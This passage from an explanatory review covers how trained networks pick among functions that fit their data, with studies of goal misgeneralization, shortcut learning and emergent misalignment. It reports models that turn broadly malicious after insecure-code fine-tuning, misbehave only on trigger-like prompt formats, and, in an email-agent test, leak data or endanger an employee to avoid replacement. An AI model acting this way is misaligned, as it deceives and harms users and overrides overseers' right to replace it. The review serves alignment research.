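The success with addition is also weaker evidence about marked inputs. It shows that networks are much more likely to learn some functions than others, but the new problems came from the same source as the training problems. If that source contained no problems with a particular mark, a network that added correctly except when the mark was present would have scored just as well.

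The dispute continued in 2026. One commenter on *Counting Arguments in AI Safety* argued that friendly goals would be rare under almost any way of counting, unless someone deliberately built them in. The post's author replied that perhaps very few of the DNA sequences that could produce a creature as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution produces legs quite reliably. The author thinks counting provides some evidence, but weaker evidence the less it reflects how developers actually train systems.

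### Evidence that doesn't come from labels

If two functions give the same answers on every input that people can label correctly, an inspector could try to tell which one a system learned by looking at how it computes its answers. Hubinger and colleagues suggest selecting systems partly by their internal workings, though they considered this out of reach in 2019. This approach assumes that the inspector is better at finding problems than the system is at hiding them. If the inspector is itself a trained system, its training may leave the same ambiguity. In the vault example, the inspector also has to identify which of the predictor's variables represent the diamond, which is the translator's job.

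A correct description of one part of a system may not predict what the whole system does. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital program that generates many plans for an operation and picks the one that a trained scoring function rates least likely to lead to a malpractice suit. An inspector who found the scoring function might expect the program to hack computers or blackmail people to prevent lawsuits. Belrose and Pope think it would more likely choose plans that happen to get extreme scores, such as cleaning the operating room forever and never operating.

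Another approach is to restrict the hypothesis class. If the letter-answering program never sees the date, no function it can learn depends on the date directly. This approach assumes the job doesn't require the date and nothing else reveals it, such as the price of the stamp or a mention of a recent event. Whoever chooses the restriction must also be sure it doesn't exclude the intended function.

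A learner can also decline to answer when the functions that fit its data disagree. The six rules that fit Mitchell's four recorded days agree on 36 of the other 92 days, so a learner could answer for those and ask a person about the remaining 56. It would never give a wrong answer, as long as the labels were correct and the intended rule was among the six. But asking helps only if someone knows the answer, and a learner that considers every possible function would have to ask about all 92 days.

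In the vault example, a system that had both reporters could act cautiously by rejecting every plan on which they disagreed, even if nobody knew which reporter was right. But it would first need a direct translator, and none of the training methods that Christiano and colleagues examined is guaranteed to produce one.

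## What trained networks learn when the data leave room

A trained network computes only one of the functions that fit its training data. To find out which one, researchers test the network in situations where those functions give different outputs. They have done this with simulated drivers, game players, robots and language models, and have also changed the training data to see whether the network learns a different function.

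### The brake light

In *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*, De Haan, Jayaraman and Levine (2019) imagine a network that learns to drive from recordings of a person driving. Each image shows the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on as soon as the driver brakes. Braking lasts for many images in a row, so the light is already on in nearly every image where the driver is braking. The rule "brake if the light is on" therefore fits the recordings almost perfectly. But a network that follows this rule on the road never starts to brake, because the light stays off until it does. If someone covers the dashboard in every image, the network has to rely on the view of the road and learns to brake for pedestrians.

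In this kind of *causal confusion*, a learner mistakes an effect of the demonstrator's action for its cause, so extra information can make it perform worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this by adding a symbol for the player's previous move to the screen in Atari games. Networks that saw the symbol needed many more demonstrations to play as well as networks that didn't, or never played as well. In Pong, the network that saw the symbol predicted the expert's moves in held-out recordings better but played worse.

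They point to the same pattern in work by Wang and others with a realistic driving simulator. An imitator that could see the car's recent path predicted held-out actions better than one that couldn't (a perplexity of 0.83 against 0.99, where lower is better). But it drove about half as far and averaged 6.5 collisions against 3.4.

Held-out recordings don't reveal the fault because the expert was driving in those too. On the road, the imitator's own actions determine what it sees next, so within seconds it can reach situations where it acts differently from the expert, even on familiar streets.

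De Haan and colleagues' remedy allows that the expert might be responding to any subset of the n features, which gives 2^n candidates. They train a single network to act on any subset, with the other features hidden. Then they either ask the expert about the situations where the candidates' actions differ most, or run the candidates and compare their rewards. The situations they ask about are distinguishing inputs, and choosing them this way took far fewer questions than a standard method that queries the expert on whatever situations the learner gets into.

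In most of these tests, the researchers added the misleading feature themselves. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with a common case that arises naturally, in which the imitator works out the previous action from past observations and repeats it. Its method uses only the recordings, with no further access to the environment.

### Capable agents with the wrong goal

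Langosco and colleagues used rewards instead of demonstrations to train agents to play the video game CoinRun, in which the agent has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agents still avoided the obstacles, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end. This is an example of *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent's skills carry over to a new situation but the agent uses them to pursue a *proxy goal* that called for nearly the same behavior as the intended goal in training.

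Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. The proxy goal was more persistent in a maze, where Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region around the upper right corner. The agents kept relying on the corner until the region was quite large.

Shah and colleagues describe an agent that learned a proxy goal even though its training data contained evidence against it. The agent was rewarded for collecting apples and never for collecting shields, which protected it from monsters. In training runs of 25 steps, monsters were almost always around, so collecting shields was usually sensible, and an agent that overvalued them did well enough. In runs of 200 steps, the agent kept collecting shields after the monsters were gone. Training on runs of 100 steps, which included periods without monsters, solved the problem.

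It is hard to predict which proxy goal an agent will learn. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line and then offered it a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so color mattered more than shape. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) found that shape usually mattered more. The results may not conflict, because it also mattered which shapes and colors were used. In Brown and Young's mazes, a cross was the most influential feature and black the least.

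Brown and Young trained 108 agents to reach one colored shape, or one and then another, and tested them on 276 pairs of objects. A single score per object correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in about 90% of held-out pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences, although their training didn't require this.

The order of training also mattered. Agents still valued features of their first goal after training on a second one. If the two goals shared a feature, the agents learned to value the second goal's other feature much less. For example, an agent trained on a red cross and then a black cross would learn little about black. Using a model with only a few variables, Brown and Young could predict much of this behavior from the training history.

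### Letting an adversary choose the mazes

Working out how common distinguishing situations have to be requires a precise definition, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues give for mazes, or *levels*. A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is best for the proxy goal is also best for the true goal. It is *C-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is best for the proxy goal falls more than C short of the best possible reward under the true goal. One such policy is enough because a mouse heading for the corner may happen to pass the cheese on its way, even in a C-distinguishing level. Training in that level would correct the mouse only if its path missed the cheese.

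Under their first theorem, described earlier, training can return the corner policy when distinguishing levels are no more common than training's error, ε. By the same theorem, if a share β of the levels in later use are C-distinguishing, that policy earns over βC less than the best policy in later use. Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, one training level in a thousand is distinguishing, and ε is 0.01. If 90% of later levels are 0.5-distinguishing, a policy within 0.01 of the best in training can earn over 0.45 less than the best one in later use.

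*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves a similar possibility result for training environments that are ambiguous between two goals.

The second theorem concerns a different training objective, *minimax expected regret*. An adversary picks the levels where the current policy falls furthest short of the best one, instead of drawing them from a fixed mix. A corner policy that falls 0.5 short of the best policy in one level in a thousand has an average regret of 0.0005 on the original mix. If the adversary shows it only those levels, its average regret rises to 0.5.

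A policy that can see the whole level can in principle act perfectly in every level, so the lowest possible worst-case regret is zero. A policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε in every level the adversary could choose, and therefore in any mix of those levels. The same bound holds for later levels if they come from that range. If the agent sees only part of each level, some regret may be unavoidable, and the bound is looser.

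Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested both kinds of training in three maze games:

- *Cheese in the corner.* The proxy goal is to reach the top left corner.
- *Cheese on a dish.* The cheese and a dish are usually in the same place, and the proxy goal is to reach the dish.
- *Keys and chests.* Only opening chests earns a reward. In most training levels there are 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key makes sense. In distinguishing levels there are 10 keys and 3 chests, and most of the keys are useless.

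Ordinary training on a fixed mix of levels led to the proxy goal until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of the mix in the corner and chest games, and about 1% in the dish game. The regret-based methods stored levels with high estimated regret and trained on those. In the corner game, all of them led to the right goal with 1% distinguishing levels, and some did so with far fewer. The strongest version also made small edits to the stored levels and used the exact best score for each level. It worked well in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000.

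In practice, the best possible score is usually unknown, so the more realistic versions used the highest score the agent had achieved in a level. This failed in the chest game, where one regret-based method did worse than ordinary training. It probably failed because an agent seldom gets a high score by luck when there are few chests, so these versions underestimate the regret in the levels that matter.

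The adversary cannot find a distinguishing level if the training levels include none. In the corner game, it could still succeed when its edits could create such levels.

### From rewards to demonstrations

The first theorem also applies to imitation if we replace average reward with average agreement with the demonstrations. Teaching sets are designed for a learner that discards a rival after a single contrary example. A network that stops training close to the best average doesn't do this, so one film with the cheese at the bottom of the left-hand column may do little if 999 others show it in the corner. The 1% to 10% thresholds come from agents trained with rewards, and there is no reason to expect the same figures for imitators.

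Adversarial selection is harder to apply to demonstrations. Without a reward, someone has to supply the right action in each maze the adversary picks, which a fixed set of recordings can't do. As a partial substitute, De Haan and colleagues ask the expert about cases where candidate policies disagree, rather than cases with high regret.

Robots trained on demonstrations with too little variety can perform the wrong task. In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) tested three policies that control robots using camera images and written instructions. All three were trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million recorded episodes from many laboratories. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a Coke can, a task from a different part of the collection. In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a policy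 on one task filmed from one viewpoint and a second task filmed from another. When asked to do the second task from the first viewpoint, the robot did the first task.

Xing and colleagues measure how strongly viewpoint and task are associated on a scale from 0 to 1. If a dataset has two equal halves that share no viewpoints or tasks, the measure is 4/(H + 4), where H is the variety of viewpoints and tasks within each half, in bits, summed over both halves. With one viewpoint and one task in each half, H is 0 and the measure is 1. With four equally common viewpoints and four equally common tasks in each half, H is 8 and the measure falls to 1/3. Even then, a learner can tell from the viewpoint which half an image belongs to, and so rule out four of the eight tasks.

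The link between viewpoint and task breaks only if the two halves of the data overlap, and the proportions matter too. Suppose both halves contain the same two viewpoints and the same two tasks, but 99% of the first half uses one viewpoint and 99% of it shows one task, while the second half favors the other viewpoint and the other task just as strongly. A learner can still guess the task from the viewpoint 98% of the time. Xing and colleagues' formula for overlapping halves would give a correlation of zero here, so it seems to hold only under an extra assumption about proportions. Their practical advice to vary viewpoints and tasks independently still holds.

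Sometimes changing the proportions of the demonstrations is enough to improve a robot's behavior. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes an experiment in which a robot had to pull a book off a shelf horizontally, or vertically if another book was lying on top. In the demonstrations, each motion appeared more often with a particular background color. With a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally when it shouldn't have, and the upper book fell. Its success rate was 44%. The researchers then identified the demonstrations responsible for the failures and rebalanced the dataset, which raised the rate to 84%. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026), which reviews such shortcuts, states that more data helps only if it adds the relevant variation.

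### Varying what should not matter

Language models can learn a shortcut when the instructions in their training data never change. Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, fine-tuned models (trained them further on a small dataset) to solve Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The 3,981 demonstrations all used the moves "up", "down", "left" and "right". The models failed completely when the instructions renamed the moves, for example to the numbers 1 to 4.

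The trained models could still solve the puzzle. Lin and colleagues tested this by instructing them to answer in numbers but accepting only the original words as correct. One model solved 93% of these puzzles because it ignored the instructions and kept answering in words. Every demonstration fit both the rule "answer with the original words" and the rule "use the words the instructions give" equally well.

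To rule out that alternative, the researchers gave the four moves new random names in each demonstration. They also tried adding written reasoning before each answer. The table shows success rates for a Qwen model.

| Training data | Familiar puzzles | Renamed moves | Larger grid, two boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98% | 0% | 19% |
| Varied names | 91% | 84–92% | 9% |
| Written reasoning | 100% | 22–80% | 28% |
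| Varied names and reasoning | 100% | 97–100% | 40% |

Varying the names solved the problem with the instructions but didn't help with harder puzzles, while reasoning helped with those but only partly with renamed moves. These figures are somewhat inflated because Lin and colleagues reported the training stage that scored best on these same tests, but the jump from 0% to over 84% is too large for that to explain.

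Leaving a case out of the training data can have the same effect as keeping an instruction constant. In *Learning When to Withdraw*, Abouzahra (2026) trained small language models to decide whether to go ahead with planned actions, such as purchase orders, when circumstances change. A model should withdraw an action if the facts or permissions supporting it no longer hold, unless another set still supports it. The original training data included no cases with another supporting set, and a model trained on that data wrongly withdrew 26 of 34 actions that still had support. Models trained on data that included such cases wrongly withdrew none or one.

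Abouzahra trained only one model on each version of the data, and the richer version also differed in other ways. Still, the study shows why average accuracy is a poor guide. The fine-tuned models all agreed with the correct decisions 77–92% of the time, compared with 45–63% for models without this training. But neither dataset included forbidden combinations of actions, and the fine-tuned models handled such combinations worse than two larger models without the training.

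### Narrow examples with broad effects

In these cases the rival was a simpler version of the task. In 2025 Jan Betley and others found a much broader rival. They fine-tuned language models on requests for Python code, paired with answers that contained undisclosed security flaws. The models then gave harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code, an effect called *emergent misalignment*. They praised Nazis, lied about facts and gave dangerous medical advice.

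The examples fit the rule "write insecure code when asked for code", but they also fit "be a malicious assistant". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control experiment by Betley's group that supports this reading. Most of the broad misbehavior disappears when the user in the examples asks for insecure code to use in a security course. The assistant's answers can stay the same, but an assistant with no ill intent would now give them too.

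Researchers still dispute why models generalize so broadly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) lists three kinds of explanation: fine-tuning strengthens a malicious persona that the model already contains, the model responds to the intent that the data imply, or the cause lies in the training process. The study of the persona subspace provides some evidence for the first. It found a pattern of internal activity that was shared by four unrelated kinds of bad data and was present before fine-tuning. Removing the pattern throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misbehavior from 27.7% of answers to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misbehavior in up to 45.4% of answers.

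If pretraining has already given the model a malicious persona, switching to it may be a smaller change than learning a special rule about code. Pretraining would then favor one function over others that also fit the training data. This would also explain why, in the same study, spreading a fixed number of bad examples over more subjects increased the broad misbehavior, since each new subject would count against the narrow rule.

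Some examples also affect the trained model more than others. According to *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026), fine-tuning on one 5% subset of the bad data led to misalignment rates of up to 60%, while another 5% subset led to 20%.

### Good examples that hide the problem

An obvious remedy is to add examples of good behavior. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Conditional misalignment* by fine-tuning GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without an instruction to format the answer as a Python string.

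Without the formatting instruction, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of its training data was insecure code. With the instruction and only 20% insecure code, the rate was 22.3% for GPT-4o and 31.2% for GPT-4.1.

They also trained a model on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 helpful conversations. Afterward, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned with the formatting instruction, about ten times the rate without it. That is only around ten answers in 2,400, mostly to two of the questions, so the later training had removed nearly all of the problem. But a test without the instruction would have missed most of what was left.

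The good examples excluded the rule "always be malicious" but not "be malicious when the prompt looks like a coding task", because they included few or no good answers to prompts of that kind. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed recipes for poisonous fish dishes with four times as many harmless recipes without fish. After training on this mix, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to a remark about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the trip was a fishing trip.

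Changing the explanation for bad examples had similar limits. After training on insecure code meant for a class, GPT-4.1 behaved well on ordinary questions, but 7.1% of its answers were misaligned when the question also mentioned a class. Another technique, *inoculation prompting*, adds an instruction during training that accounts for the bad behavior. Dubiński and colleagues trained models on answers that matched Hitler's biography, using the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Most of the resulting models rarely or never said they were Hitler when given no instruction, but nearly always did when given this one. They often did so even when told never to adopt unexpected characters, which suggests that the prompt's wording mattered more than its meaning.

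### Where the behavior spreads

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) asked which properties of the examples determine where bad behavior appears. They wrote good and bad answers for all twelve combinations of three subjects (medicine, finance and sports) and four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing). They then fine-tuned a model on bad answers from one combination at a time and tested it on all twelve.

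The behavior spread more readily to the same task in another subject than to another task in the same subject. For example, a model trained on bad medical tutoring was likely to be a bad sports tutor too. A small model trained from scratch on artificial sequences, whose similarity the researchers could control, showed the same pattern. There, behavior also spread further from tasks the model had learned well.

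Some prompts left more room for harmful answers than others. A question about a risky investment allows a fluent but harmful answer, while a request to summarize a passage about mathematics hardly does. A test set with many prompts like the summary request will make a model look safer than it is.

Good behavior spread more easily than bad. Further training on good answers from almost any of the twelve combinations brought the average rate of misaligned answers close to zero. This is consistent with Dubiński and colleagues' findings, because an average over 240 varied prompts can be near zero while problems remain on prompts with a particular format.

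Demonstrations can also pass on behavior that nobody can see in them. Askin and colleagues had a misaligned teacher model answer harmless prompts, then removed every answer that looked misaligned. Student models trained on the rest still became misaligned. Averaged over four teachers, one student model's misalignment rate was 57.6%, compared with 6.7% before training and 83.3% for the teachers. When the prompts were mathematics problems instead of varied ones, the rate was 25.6%, despite over six times as many examples.

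Researchers had a teacher model score answers written by another model to separate the teacher's influence from that of the text. A teacher trained on bad medical tutoring produced a student with a misalignment rate of 52.8% when the teacher had written the answers itself, and 51.7% when they came from a model trained on bad sports summaries. The teacher's identity mattered far more than the source of the answers. The student and teacher started from the same model in these experiments, and the effect may be weaker between unrelated models.

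### Giving reasons as well as examples

A demonstrator can also tell a language model why the examples are right. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) did this with conversations in which the assistant preferred some cheeses to others, such as cream cheese to Brie. These preferences could reflect a general liking for affordable things, a liking for American things, or no wider value at all.

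Two models were trained on the same conversations about cheese preferences. Before that, one was trained on synthetic documents that attributed the preferences to affordability, and the other on documents that attributed them to a liking for America. Afterward, the first model tended to prefer affordable art, transport and clothes, and the second expressed more pro-American political views. Training on the documents alone had a weaker effect.

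Li and colleagues then tried the method on a more serious problem. They put a model in charge of a company's email and let it discover that it might be replaced. The model could try to prevent this by, for example, leaking data or endangering an employee. The training examples were only short conversations, but the documents explained why an AI shouldn't act to preserve itself. Training on both reduced harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one model and from 54% to 7% in another. Training on examples with written reasoning but no documents reduced them to 48% and 14%.

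The documents also reduced the number of examples needed by a factor of 10 to 60, depending on the model and the type of example. But in one model, training on the largest number of examples with written reasoning worked about as well without the documents as with them.

Written rules can be misread too, as Kripke's skeptic pointed out about the word "count". Some models that had learned only a list of rules reinterpreted them to justify harmful actions. One model did this 20% of the time. Adding more detailed rules lowered the figure to 12%, and adding explanations of the same length lowered it to 2%.

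Other work gives some support to training on reasons. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites a finding that examples explaining why a response is appropriate work better than examples that only show the right action. *RoboTalk* (2026) trained models to coordinate several robots and found that more demonstrations of the same tasks didn't reliably help with new ones, but adding written rationales raised one model's success on new tasks from 50% to 71%. *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, which follows Li and colleagues' approach with Gemini 3 Flash, found that fine-tuning on conversations made positive traits carry over to unfamiliar situations.

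OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) reports a less encouraging result. The researchers trained a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about AIs that behave well, and another on documents about AIs that behave badly. They then trained both to reason about mathematics and code. The models differed on questions close to the documents, but not consistently in ordinary conversations or when acting as agents.

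Unlike Li and colleagues' experiment, that one used documents that described fictional scenarios instead of explaining a set of principles, and it did not follow them with examples of good behavior. It therefore provides little evidence about combining reasons with examples, but it is evidence against relying on documents alone.

### What each change requires

| Change to the data | What someone has to supply |
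|---|---|
| Counterexamples | Situations that exclude the rival, with correct answers, and enough of them to affect the average |
| Adversarial selection | A way to generate situations, a reliable reward in them, and a good estimate of the best possible score |
| Varied context | A list of features that shouldn't decide the answer, and a way to vary them independently |
| Stated reasons | A learner that can use text, an accurate account of the intended rule, and examples to go with it |

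Counterexamples are the most efficient option for a demonstrator who already suspects a particular rival rule. Without a specific suspicion, the demonstrator may get more from varying the context, since each feature that varies independently of the answer rules out the shortcuts that depend on it. The demonstrator still has to guess which features matter, and few people would have thought to vary the names of the moves in Sokoban before seeing a model fail.

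Adversarial selection needs no such guess, but it has the strictest requirements. So far, the evidence for it here comes from small mazes. If the reward is wrong in a rare maze, the adversary may repeatedly train the agent on that mistake.

Stated reasons also work without a list of rival rules, because they describe the intended rule directly. They can cover inputs that nobody can demonstrate, such as a letter containing the factors of RSA-2048. But nobody could test beforehand whether the network would act on those reasons when it received such a letter.
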